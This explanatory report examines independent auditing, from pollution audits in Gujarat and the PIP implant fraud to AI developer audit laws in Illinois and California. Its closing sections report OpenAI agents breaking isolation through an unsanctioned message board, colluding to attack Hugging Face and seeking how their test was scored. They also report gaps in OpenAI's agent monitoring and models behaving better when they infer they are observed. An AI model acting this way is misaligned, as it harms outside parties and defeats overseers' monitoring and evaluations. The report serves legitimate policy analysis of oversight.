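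The rules contained several safeguards. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year. No audit firm could keep the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certification. Even so, according to *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), regulators, auditors and plants all said the reports were unreliable. Plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but doing one properly at a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the samples.

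The experiment covered 473 plants, mostly textile factories, in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them under a new system for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool of research money paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per plant.
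- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced back-checks on 20% of the readings. A back-check is a second measurement by someone else, made to find out whether the first was true. It typically took place about ten days after the audit, at the same spot and for the same pollutants.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

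Late in the second year, the researchers also back-checked plants under the old system, without warning their auditors. They could then compare the auditors' reports with a second measurement in both groups.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for smoke particles, but the back-checks found 59% above it. Auditors also reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, where the back-checks found only 19%. Duflo and colleagues considered whether plants might be controlling their emissions to stay just below the limit, but then the back-check readings would have clustered there too, and they did not.

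The table combines all the pollutants.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to back-checks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Difference | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |
| Chance that a reading reported as within the limit really was | 66% at most | 92% at most |

The last row divides the first by the second. It assumes that auditors never reported a clean reading as a violation. If they sometimes did, the true figures are lower. Under the old system, a regulator who ignored the audits could have assumed that a reading had a 56% chance of being legal. A favorable audit raised that to 66% at most, a small gain from a compulsory yearly inspection. Under the new system, a favorable audit raised it from 62% to as much as 92%.

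The reform therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at the plants in the new one. This makes it unlikely that the reform worked mainly by attracting more honest auditors, or that the old reports were wrong because auditors lacked skill.

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that plants in the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations (a unit based on how much the readings normally vary). Nearly all the improvement came from the worst polluters. Water pollution fell, but the change in air pollution and the increase in the share of readings within the limit were both too small to distinguish from chance.

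The board's penalties probably explain this pattern. It threatened to close plants or cut off their utilities in more than 70% of cases where it found pollution above ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was less than one and a half times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest audit. The average also depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the old system. Capping the extreme 1% of readings reduces the estimated effect to 0.11, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were real.

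### Why nobody knows which part worked

The researchers introduced the changes together because 473 plants were too few to test each one separately. The experiment therefore cannot show, for example, whether random assignment would have worked without back-checks.

Higher pay, checks on auditors' work and random assignment seem to depend on one another. If auditors earn more but nobody checks their work, they can pocket the increase or pass some of it back to the plant. If someone checks their work but plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency still helps an auditor win work. If auditors are assigned at random but paid too little, they can't afford to take the samples. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires in which higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

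Two further findings give some idea of the separate effects, though neither comes from random assignment. Reported pollution in the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect auditors' pay. And auditors seem to have become more accurate at plants in the old system after a back-check at one of their clients, perhaps because they realized that someone might check those plants too.

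The accuracy bonus was probably too small to have worked alone. The researchers estimated that a proper audit cost the auditor about 26,000 rupees per plant in travel, sampling and laboratory charges, but the highest rate of pay was only 17,500 rupees above the lowest. An auditor interested only in that year's income would have skipped the work and accepted the lowest rate. Many did the work anyway, so they may have feared losing future assignments or their certification.

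The same figures show how large the penalty must be for back-checks to deter false reports. If an auditor saves 26,000 rupees by inventing a report, faces a 20% chance of a back-check, and a back-check always exposes a false report, the penalty must exceed 130,000 rupees, or about three audit fees. If a back-check exposes only one false report in four, the penalty must exceed 520,000 rupees, or nearly 12 fees. Any bribe from the plant would raise both minimum penalties.

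### From a pollution reading to a safety judgement

A back-check would expose most false pollution readings, because a second person with the same equipment can repeat the measurement within days and the law sets the limit. It would probably expose far fewer false safety judgements. Honest engineers can disagree about whether a simulator reproduces the way patients walk, and honest biologists can disagree about whether an AI model significantly helps someone make a weapon. It may take years to learn who was right. Paying auditors to agree with a back-checker could then do harm, because they would have a reason to guess the checker's opinion and suppress their own.

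But much of a safety audit consists of facts that someone else can recheck, such as which specimen the company tested and how many times it ran the test. To check auditors' judgement, a regulator could occasionally give them a case with a known defect and see who finds it.

Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other industries or countries. The experiment lasted only two years, and back-checkers might eventually start colluding with the auditors. The experiment is still the best available evidence on what happens when a firm loses control over its auditor.

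### How industrial silicone got past TÜV Rheinland

More than 400,000 women in 68 countries received breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), according to FDAnews' *French court overturns ruling in implant suit*. The approved design specified a medical silicone gel from the supplier NuSil, but from October 2002 PIP filled many of the implants with an unapproved industrial silicone.

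PIP had chosen TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, as its notified body. TÜV had to examine the design file and audit the quality system, PIP's written procedures for controlling design and production. The audits were supposed to show whether PIP followed those procedures. TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) says that the company's role did not include testing the finished implants.

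TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. During that period it never inspected the business records or had an implant examined, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017), which relied on a German court's account of the facts. When PIP's employees learned that an audit was coming, they hid the unapproved gel and deleted its purchases from the company's computer records.

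PIP did not falsify its records of buying NuSil gel, the approved filling. The Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by France's highest civil court, reports that these purchases fell sharply from 2002. In 2004 PIP bought none, yet it made about 20,000 of the implants that were supposed to contain the gel, as many as in the previous three years combined.

TÜV argued that the comparison was harder than it sounds, because an auditor would have had to separate this gel from PIP's many other raw materials, including other silicones from the same supplier, and allow for existing stocks and cancelled orders. It also said that PIP's implants had ruptured about as often as other companies' until late 2009. These are fair points about an ordinary year, but an auditor should have questioned how PIP kept up production for a full year without buying the main ingredient.

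French health inspectors found the wrong gel during a two-day inspection in March 2010. They may have had more reason for suspicion than TÜV's auditors, because reported ruptures had recently increased. PIP went into liquidation two weeks later. French criminal courts convicted its managers of fraud and treated TÜV as one of the victims, though TÜV could also have been careless in failing to notice the fraud.

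### What the courts expected of TÜV

PIP was bankrupt, so patients sued TÜV, the company that had certified it. Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and had them removed in 2012, claimed €40,000. She argued that TÜV would have discovered the fraud if it had checked the delivery notes and invoices. Two German courts rejected her claim, and a third asked the EU's Court of Justice what the law required of a notified body.

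The Court of Justice ruled in February 2017 that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, examine devices or read a manufacturer's business records. But if there was evidence that a device might not comply, the body had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. Palmer and Campbell (2017) explain in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* that the court also confirmed that notified bodies exist to protect the final users of devices, but left national courts to decide whether patients could claim damages directly.

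This meant that an auditor had to read the records if there was a warning sign, but in PIP's case the clearest warning sign was in the records. The French courts resolved this by looking at what the auditors had done. Several had told criminal investigators that checking the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps of an audit, and TÜV's teams had checked PIP's purchasing department. The Cour de cassation therefore accepted in May 2023 that the mismatch between gel and implants was an obvious anomaly that justified a surprise visit. It also accepted that simply asking NuSil how much gel it had delivered would have confirmed the problem.

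The French courts took years to reach this position. A commercial court in Toulon held TÜV liable in 2013, but an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence found no fault in 2015. The Cour de cassation overturned that decision in 2018 and sent the case to the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021). In a separate case, the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021) became the first French appeal court to hold TÜV liable. According to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021), it awarded €3,000 to each plaintiff, and more than 13,000 women were due compensation.

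In 2023 the Cour de cassation upheld the finding that TÜV had breached its duties but cancelled the compensation. The appeal court had held TÜV responsible for implants sold since April 2001, although the fraud began in late 2002 and the November 2004 visit was the first at which the auditors should have noticed the mismatch. The case went to a court in Lyon to decide what TÜV owed. Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, cite two more French rulings from 2024 under which the certifier could be liable.

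German courts were slower to accept liability. Before the Court of Justice ruled, every German court that had considered the question had refused to hold TÜV liable, according to National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*. Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's claim in June 2017 because the lower courts had not found any warning sign that TÜV had ignored. In February 2020, in a case brought by a health insurer, the same court held that the rules on notified bodies protect patients and that a body that breaks them can owe damages. It sent that case back to an appeal court in Nuremberg. French and German law now appear closer than the early results suggest. The courts differed mainly on the facts, and the French judges could draw on a criminal investigation that had reconstructed PIP's purchases.

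### The fake hip

PIP deceived its notified body. In 2012, reporters from The BMJ and The Daily Telegraph tested whether a notified body would approve a flawed design that was accurately described to it. They posed as representatives of an invented Chinese manufacturer and sought approval for a metal-on-metal hip, using a technical file based on hips that had already failed in patients. A notified body in Slovakia was prepared to approve the design.

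One such test cannot show how common the problem was, especially because the reporters were looking for lenient bodies. But manufacturers could look for them too. A certificate from any notified body gave access to the whole EU market, so strict bodies offered little protection if a company could choose a lenient one.

The EU tightened its supervision of notified bodies in 2013, when experts from the Commission and other member states began to join national authorities in assessing them. The Commission also recommended surprise visits at least once every three years, and told notified bodies to compare the quantity of important raw materials with the quantity of finished products, a check that would have exposed PIP. The 2017 regulation made surprise visits compulsory, though only once every five years, and requires the notified body to test samples of the product during or after the visit.

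A government that makes auditors stricter also has to make sure that there are enough of them. In the EU, about 80 notified bodies could certify medical devices in 2012. Fewer than 60 remained by 2017, and a little over 50 had qualified under the new regulation by 2025. Some of the weakest bodies probably disappeared, but others may have left because the work had become too expensive. The remaining bodies could not handle all the applications in time, so in 2023 the EU gave manufacturers until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device, to move their older products to the new rules. Patients therefore kept receiving devices approved under the old system for longer than the legislature had planned.

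### Laboratories for children's products

The US rules on children's products rely on laboratories more than on auditors. CPSC accepts a laboratory only if it is accredited to ISO/IEC 17025, an international standard for the competence of testing laboratories. An accreditation body examines the laboratory's staff, equipment and methods, and periodically reassesses them. The body does not repeat every test, so accreditation is better evidence that a laboratory can measure lead correctly than that it did so for a particular toy.

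CPSC calls a laboratory "firewalled" if the manufacturer holds a significant ownership stake in it. Before accepting one, CPSC must find that it would protect consumers at least as well as an independent laboratory, and the laboratory's staff must be able to tell CPSC confidentially if the owner pressures them. In 2009, CPSC accepted several laboratories belonging to Mattel, which had recalled large numbers of toys for lead paint two years earlier.

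Allowing this may be reasonable, because a large toymaker's own laboratory knows the products, can test them early and often, and may have better equipment than a cheap outside laboratory. An independent laboratory that earns most of its income from one customer might be under as much pressure and have no firewall. But the firewall depends on employees being willing to report the company that pays them. CPSC could strengthen it by sending some of the same toys to another laboratory, as the Gujarat researchers did with pollution samples.

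After Congress passed the 2008 law, toy recalls fell from 172 in fiscal year 2008 to 34 in 2011, by CPSC's count, and recalls for lead fell from 19 to 4. This is encouraging, but several other things changed at the same time. The law also lowered the lead limit and raised penalties, and CPSC paid more attention to imports. The scandals of 2007 had also made 2008 an unusually bad year, so recalls would probably have fallen anyway.

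The timing also weakens the case that outside laboratories caused the fall in recalls. Outside testing for lead in paint became compulsory in December 2008, but CPSC postponed enforcement of outside testing for lead in the rest of the product until the end of 2011. Most of the fall in recalls came before then. Recalls also measure what officials find, not how much lead children are exposed to. In a convincing study, researchers would have bought similar toys before and after the testing requirement began, measured the lead in them, and compared the change with the change in products that did not need outside tests.

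Outside testing costs more per toy when a manufacturer makes fewer of them. If testing a design costs $1,000, it adds one cent to each of 100,000 plastic cars but $10 to each of 100 wooden trains. Congress responded in 2011 by letting CPSC relieve very small manufacturers of some outside tests, though not those for the most serious hazards, such as lead paint. An outside laboratory tests only for what the rules cover, so it would not have caught a hazard like the Rock 'n Play's angle.

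### Copied results from device laboratories

Medical device makers often send their products to outside laboratories for testing, for example to find out whether a material irritates living tissue. In February 2024, the FDA warned manufacturers that it was receiving a growing amount of unreliable data from such laboratories, many of them in China and India. Some laboratories had invented data or copied them from tests of other devices.

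In September 2024, the FDA sent warning letters to two Chinese laboratories, Mid-Link Technology Testing and a testing institute at Soochow University. Because it had found falsified or otherwise invalid data, the FDA announced in May 2025 that it would reject all study data from both laboratories until they had dealt with the problems.

The manufacturers may not have known about the copying, because a company that orders one test sees only one report, and a copied report can look normal. FDA receives reports from many customers of the same laboratory, so it can notice when two different devices have identical results. An agency that receives only summaries, as California does under SB 53, is much less likely to spot this.

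Rejecting the data also penalizes the laboratory's customers, who may have to pay for new tests and wait months longer to sell their devices. This is harsh on a company that acted in good faith, but it gives every manufacturer a reason to visit a laboratory, ask for the raw data and question an unusually low price.

### Six choices in designing an audit

The evidence from Gujarat favors taking the choice of auditor away from the firm. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that the state made this change permanent in 2015 and that its software now assigns auditors at random, so neither auditors nor officials can influence the choice. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since adopted random assignment in national rules, but those rules also mention audits that a project's owner assigns, so it is unclear how far random assignment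 extends.

A randomly chosen auditor may have to learn a complicated business, so Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for such businesses. Random selection may be impractical in a field with only four or five competent auditors, some of whom already consult for the firm. The regulator could then choose the auditor, or the firm could choose but need permission to dismiss the auditor.

The auditor's fee can come from the firm, provided that the firm cannot change the amount or withhold it after a bad report. Under Gujarat's permanent system, the plants pay a fixed fee. Duflo and colleagues also cite a comparison of two credit-rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

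The fee has to cover the work. An assessor can estimate the days and tests an audit requires and check whether the fee would cover them. If the fee is less than the cost of the samples alone, the audit is probably not genuine. A flat fee is hard to manipulate but underpays auditors for difficult cases, so a published scale based on the firm's size and complexity would usually be better. In Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant in total, including new pollution equipment, and produced benefits of $7,300 per plant.

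An auditor should be able to arrive unannounced, take samples, read purchasing records and contact suppliers. PIP's employees could hide the gel because they knew when TÜV was coming. Even the reformed audits in Gujarat took place on dates the plants knew, so a plant could have run its filters properly only on that day.

Surprise visits disrupt work, and giving auditors wide access puts trade secrets at risk. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. This protects the company, but the other auditors have to rely on the conclusions of the few who saw the material.

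A firm with a weak plan can pass an audit based mainly on its own criteria, like the audits Illinois will require, as long as it follows the plan. In Gujarat, the law set a limit for each pollutant, whereas TÜV mostly had to determine whether PIP had suitable procedures and followed them.

Outside criteria solve that problem only if they are good. ASTM's 30-degree limit came from outside Fisher-Price, at least formally, and an auditor who applied it would have approved the Rock 'n Play. Someone also has to keep the criteria up to date, which is expensive in a fast-moving field. A reasonable compromise is for the auditor to give two opinions, one on whether the firm kept its promises and one on whether those promises were adequate.

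The back-checkers who reviewed auditors' work in Gujarat came from colleges that did not compete with the auditors for the plants' business, so they had no obvious reason to protect or discredit them. A regulator that checks half as often must double the penalty to deter the same fraud. For AI, Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modeled on the US board that oversees the accountants of listed companies. Such a body would need its own technical staff to check more than the auditors' paperwork.

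If the firm goes bankrupt, as PIP did, the auditor may be the only party left to compensate the victims. The risk of being held liable should make auditors more careful. But the PIP cases were still in the courts 13 years after the fraud was discovered, which is too slow to influence most auditors' decisions.

Heavy liability also has drawbacks. One of the German courts that rejected Schmitt's claim worried that extending TÜV's contract to patients would expand its liability indefinitely. Auditors facing unlimited claims may charge more, avoid risky clients, or define their task so narrowly that they can hardly be blamed for anything. Compulsory insurance and a cap on liability for honest mistakes would limit these effects. EU law already required most notified bodies to carry insurance in PIP's time. The cap should not protect an auditor who saw a warning sign and ignored it. To help prove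 such cases, the law could require auditors to record which documents they examined, what anomalies they found, and why they accepted the firm's explanation.

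## Audits of AI developers: laws and practice

In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028. Each developer will choose and pay its own auditor, as factories in Gujarat did before the reform and as PIP did when it hired TÜV. California had twice come close to adopting a similar requirement.

### California's two earlier attempts

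SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024, would have required a yearly audit of developers' compliance with the bill, starting in January 2026. The bill's duties went well beyond publishing a framework. As the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) explains, developers would have needed a way to shut their models down. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. An auditor could hardly have checked compliance with that rule without judging how dangerous the model was.

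Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He agreed that developers should adopt safety protocols, but complained that it lacked an "empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". A working group he then convened recommended third-party assessments.

In July 2025, the Assembly committee accordingly added a narrower yearly audit to SB 53. It would have covered only whether developers complied with their own safety protocols, and it would have started in 2030 to give the small auditing industry time to grow. By September the bill no longer included the audit, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed its removal first among the changes made to address opponents' concerns.

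Legislators also proposed audits for companion chatbots and for AI in health care. As of July 2026, none of California's proposed AI audit requirements had become law, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The committee quotes a letter in which the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups called the AI auditing system "virtually non-existent". The committee inferred that the main obstacle was the lack of rules on who may audit and by what standards, not a lack of interest. That inference is generous, because a company that doesn't want to be audited can also call for better auditors as a way to delay.

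### The Illinois audit

The law passed by the Illinois General Assembly requires a large developer to retain an auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The duty to publish a framework begins on the same day, so an auditor in early 2028 would have little conduct under the law to examine.

The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. These rules would stop a developer from hiring its own subsidiary or paying a bonus for a clean report, but not from replacing a strict auditor the following year. The act also sets no waiting period before an auditor's staff can take jobs at the developer. Because the law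 covers only a handful of companies, an audit firm that upsets one client could lose a large share of this business.

The auditor may see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to read sensitive material on its premises, and may restrict copying and note-taking. These limits protect secrets but make it harder for others to check the audit later. The act does not expressly give the auditor a right to interview staff or run its own tests on a model.

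The auditor then writes a signed report on whether the developer has "substantially complied". The report must describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, assess the developer's internal controls in detail, and explain the audit's methods and any conflicts of interest. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. The officials can also request the report, but only in redacted form, so an official who suspects that a redaction hides a problem would need some other legal power to see the full text.

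The audit covers compliance, not whether the framework is adequate, so a developer with a lenient pass mark can still get a clean report. However, the section that the auditor must check also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a developer has told the public that its model poses little risk, an ambitious auditor could ask whether the evidence supports that claim, which would mean examining the quality of the tests. The act excuses statements that are reasonable and made in good faith, so a more cautious auditor could probably accept the claim on that basis.

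A developer that skips the audit faces the same penalties as it would for other violations. An unfavorable report carries no penalty by itself and does not block a release, though it would give the attorney general evidence of any violation. The act sets no penalty for an auditor who signs a false report.

The Great American AI Act, the federal discussion draft, would go further. According to the committee's analysis of SB 813, a federal center would license audit organizations, which large developers would have to hire twice a year. The auditors would have access to staff and records, and would assess both compliance and whether the developer's framework was adequate. The draft would also pre-empt state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). If Congress passed it as written, Illinois might lose its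 state audit, but the federal audit might protect its residents better.

### California's registry and the ASSURE Act

On September 9, 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that regulate AI auditors. Neither law requires a developer to have an audit, although StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) refers to the state's "new audit requirements".

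Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency must develop criteria by January 1, 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets these organizations charge the companies they assess market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. In a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system, an audit done to a standard identified under the law is relevant but not conclusive, so a developer might buy one partly to show that it took care.

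An earlier version of the bill would have created a seven-member commission to write two sets of standards, one for minimum compliance and one for more advanced safety. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not master every industry that uses AI. The legislature removed the commission and the standards on August 24. BSA, a software industry association, welcomed the change but still called a state system for designating auditors "premature". California therefore has a process for recognizing good auditors but no state standard for them to apply to a model.

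AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors. From January 1, 2029, anyone who sells or conducts an audit of the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law must register. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not evaluate their own work or assign anyone to an audit who, in the previous 12 months, held a position of responsibility at the company in the area under audit. The audit report must disclose its limitations, including any material gaps in the auditor's access. Auditors must keep the supporting documents for ten years, and the state can remove them from the registry for violations. Accountants can satisfy many of these rules by following their own professional standards.

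Earlier versions of the bill barred an auditor from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit, but the legislature weakened this protection. The final law bars individuals from seeking or negotiating such a job only while they are working on the audit, so an auditor could apply the day after finishing. The registry will open a year after the Illinois audits begin.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee and wrote AB 1405, introduced the ASSURE Act, or AB 1, on December 7, 2026. The state, rather than the developer, would choose evaluators and assign them to work inside the largest developers, according to her office's *The AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act* (2026). Developers would also have to assess catastrophic risk before using a frontier model internally, and the state's emergency services office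 could issue emergency orders.

The bill defines a large developer as one that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. This would cover a well-funded start-up with few customers, which SB 53's revenue test does not. Washenko (2026) notes in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* that the bill would bring more companies under the state's rules. Mowshowitz (2026) strongly endorses the bill in *RTFB* but expects its drafters to fix some technical problems. The bill still has to pass both houses, and California's record with audit requirements is poor.

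Virginia has taken a smaller step. It asked a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system for auditors, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

### Earlier audit laws for hiring tools and online platforms

New York City has required audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses such a tool must have had an independent auditor test it for bias within the past year, and must post a summary of the results. The city's rules specify the main calculation, in which the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the group that the tool selects most often. If a tool advances 50% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.6. The rules set no minimum ratio, so an employer that posts 0.6 has complied with this law, though it may still be violating discrimination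 law.

Wright and colleagues, in *Null Compliance* (2024), searched the websites of 391 employers and found audit results from 18 of them and the required notices to applicants from 13. The other 373 may not have broken the audit law, because it applies only when a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgment, and the employer makes the initial decision about whether its tool does. An applicant who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has no such tool, has decided that its tool falls outside the law, or is ignoring the law.

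The city did little to check whether companies complied. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints, but most of the test calls that the comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline about hiring tools did not reach the department.

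Identifying the companies that must be audited is easier under the EU's Digital Services Act, because the Commission publicly names them. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. The independence rules are stricter than Illinois's. An auditor may not have sold the company related non-audit services in the 12 months before the audit, must agree not to sell it any in the 12 months after, and may not audit the same company for more than ten years in a row. If the result is not fully positive, the company has a month to explain how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations or why it won't.

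The first audit reports under the EU's Digital Services Act appeared in late 2024, many of them from large accounting firms. Auditors could easily check concrete duties, such as whether a platform had a contact point for users. It was harder to judge whether a platform had taken "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against risks to elections or children. Under the Commission's audit rules, a platform must give the auditor the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance. Where the act was vague, several auditors relied on the platform's own definitions and benchmarks.

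| Law or proposal | Who chooses the auditor | What the auditor judges | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | The developer | Compliance with the bill, including its ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Vetoed in 2024 |
| California SB 53, July 2025 version | The developer | Compliance with the developer's own protocol | Audit dropped in 2025 |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | Compliance with the act, including the developer's own framework | From 2028 |
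| Great American AI Act | The developer, from licensed organizations | Compliance and the adequacy of the framework | Discussion draft |
| California ASSURE Act | The state | Continuing oversight from inside the company | Introduced in December 2026 |
| New York City Local Law 144 | The employer | Bias ratios defined by the city, with no pass mark | Enforced since 2023 |
| EU Digital Services Act | The platform | Compliance with the act, partly against the platform's own benchmarks | In force; first reports in 2024 |

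### Four levels of assurance

Audits with the same title can justify very different conclusions, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels. At higher levels, the auditor takes less on trust and examines more of the company.

| Level | How the auditor works | What the auditor can conclude | Feasibility in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company | Mainly how a particular system performs | Feasible; the best of current practice |
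| AAL-2 | Gets more non-public information and relies less on the company's statements | How well the company manages risk more generally, as well as how the system performs | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Takes still fewer assumptions for granted | Findings on the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks, with more confidence | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Allows for the possibility that the company is trying to deceive it | That the company has not deceived it in any way that materially matters | Not yet feasible |

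If a developer says it tested its final model for biological risk with the safeguards off, an AAL-1 auditor might confirm the score by repeating the test on the model the developer supplies. The auditor would largely have to trust that this was the final model. An AAL-2 auditor might compare the model with internal records and interview the staff who ran the test. A developer willing to forge the records could still fool this auditor, as PIP fooled TÜV, and an auditor could rule out such deception only at AAL-4.

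Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI generally, and they want companies, philanthropists and governments to fund the research needed for the two highest levels. Several contributors work for organizations that assess AI systems or insure their risks, so they could gain from greater demand for audits. However, the group acknowledges that the most reliable kind of audit does not yet exist, which someone only trying to sell audits might have omitted.

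The Illinois act does not specify an assurance level. The access it gives auditors and the assessment of internal controls it requires resemble AAL-2 in some respects, but the auditor need not evaluate the models. An auditor that read a few files and one that spent months inside the company could both report substantial compliance. Readers would have to compare the reports' methodology sections to see the difference.

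### Outside reviews of OpenAI

Most outside reviews so far have been voluntary, under terms that the developer negotiates with the reviewer. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, METR carried out one of the most prominent reviews. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published the following month, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack.

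To conclude that the agents' main goal was to learn how their test was scored, METR probably needed evidence of what they wrote and reasoned, as well as of the damage. Its inquiry was more like an accident investigation than like the Illinois audit, because it began after the harm and examined the agents' behavior. An Illinois auditor would have to check whether the company had kept its promises.

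METR published a second review, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, in October 2026. Two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI used to monitor its own AI agents. They had deep access and found, among other gaps, that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the testing began. OpenAI says it now monitors all such runs for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

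This was a useful result for three weeks' work by two people. A company's own description of its monitoring system would probably not have revealed the same gaps. But the review covered only one OpenAI system as of July 21, so it is not a judgment on OpenAI's safety in general.

Deep access can reduce a reviewer's independence. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI shared sensitive information with it, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report before publication. METR disclosed this condition and said it had not applied to its other published reports. METR's later *Frontier Risk Report* had no such condition, so a developer can evidently share secrets without controlling the text, and a law could make that the normal arrangement.

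### Objections to mandatory audits

There may not be enough qualified auditors. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), two founders of an AI assurance company, argue in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that Illinois has described a profession that does not exist. Accounting firms know how to check an organization against written controls but lack a tested way to bring in expertise on frontier models. Evaluation laboratories have that expertise, but they mostly test models, and many have research relationships with the developers. The founders think the act forbids such relationships. That seems too strong, because the act bans a financial interest, and an unpaid research partnership may not count as one.

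Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team (*Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, September 2026). If he is right, a small firm could not do the work alone, but Brundage and colleagues suggest that several organizations could share an audit. There are also few developers to audit. If ten companies each needed a team of 20, the country would need 200 auditors, which is difficult but not absurd. A legal requirement would give people a reason to train for the job. The danger is that, in the meantime, the state accepts weak auditors or developers hire the few people who could audit them.

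The methods are also immature. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it remains very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend. People also disagree about which risks matter most. According to Krywko, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce reported in August that models behaved somewhat differently depending on who they inferred was using them. The average effects were small, but models answered more cautiously when they inferred that the user worked at an AI laboratory. Auditors may therefore see better behavior than usual if models recognize them as auditors.

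Chiodo's answer is to sample how a model behaves when it does not detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replies that random samples do not let assessors anticipate new problems. Audits seem to need both random samples and tests that look for new problems. But this objection applies much more strongly to an audit that declares a model safe than to one that checks facts, such as which version the developer tested. The Center for Democracy and Technology has doubts about methods but thinks outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in expertise that the developer lacks.

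An auditor also depends on the developer for access. Chiodo says that giving an auditor a million documents is as useless as giving it none, because auditors mainly need to talk to people. The Illinois act has a serious weakness here, since it refers to materials rather than people. The obvious remedy is to put evaluators inside the company, as the ASSURE Act would. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also proposed this in September 2026, with evaluators having a right to publish and access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams.

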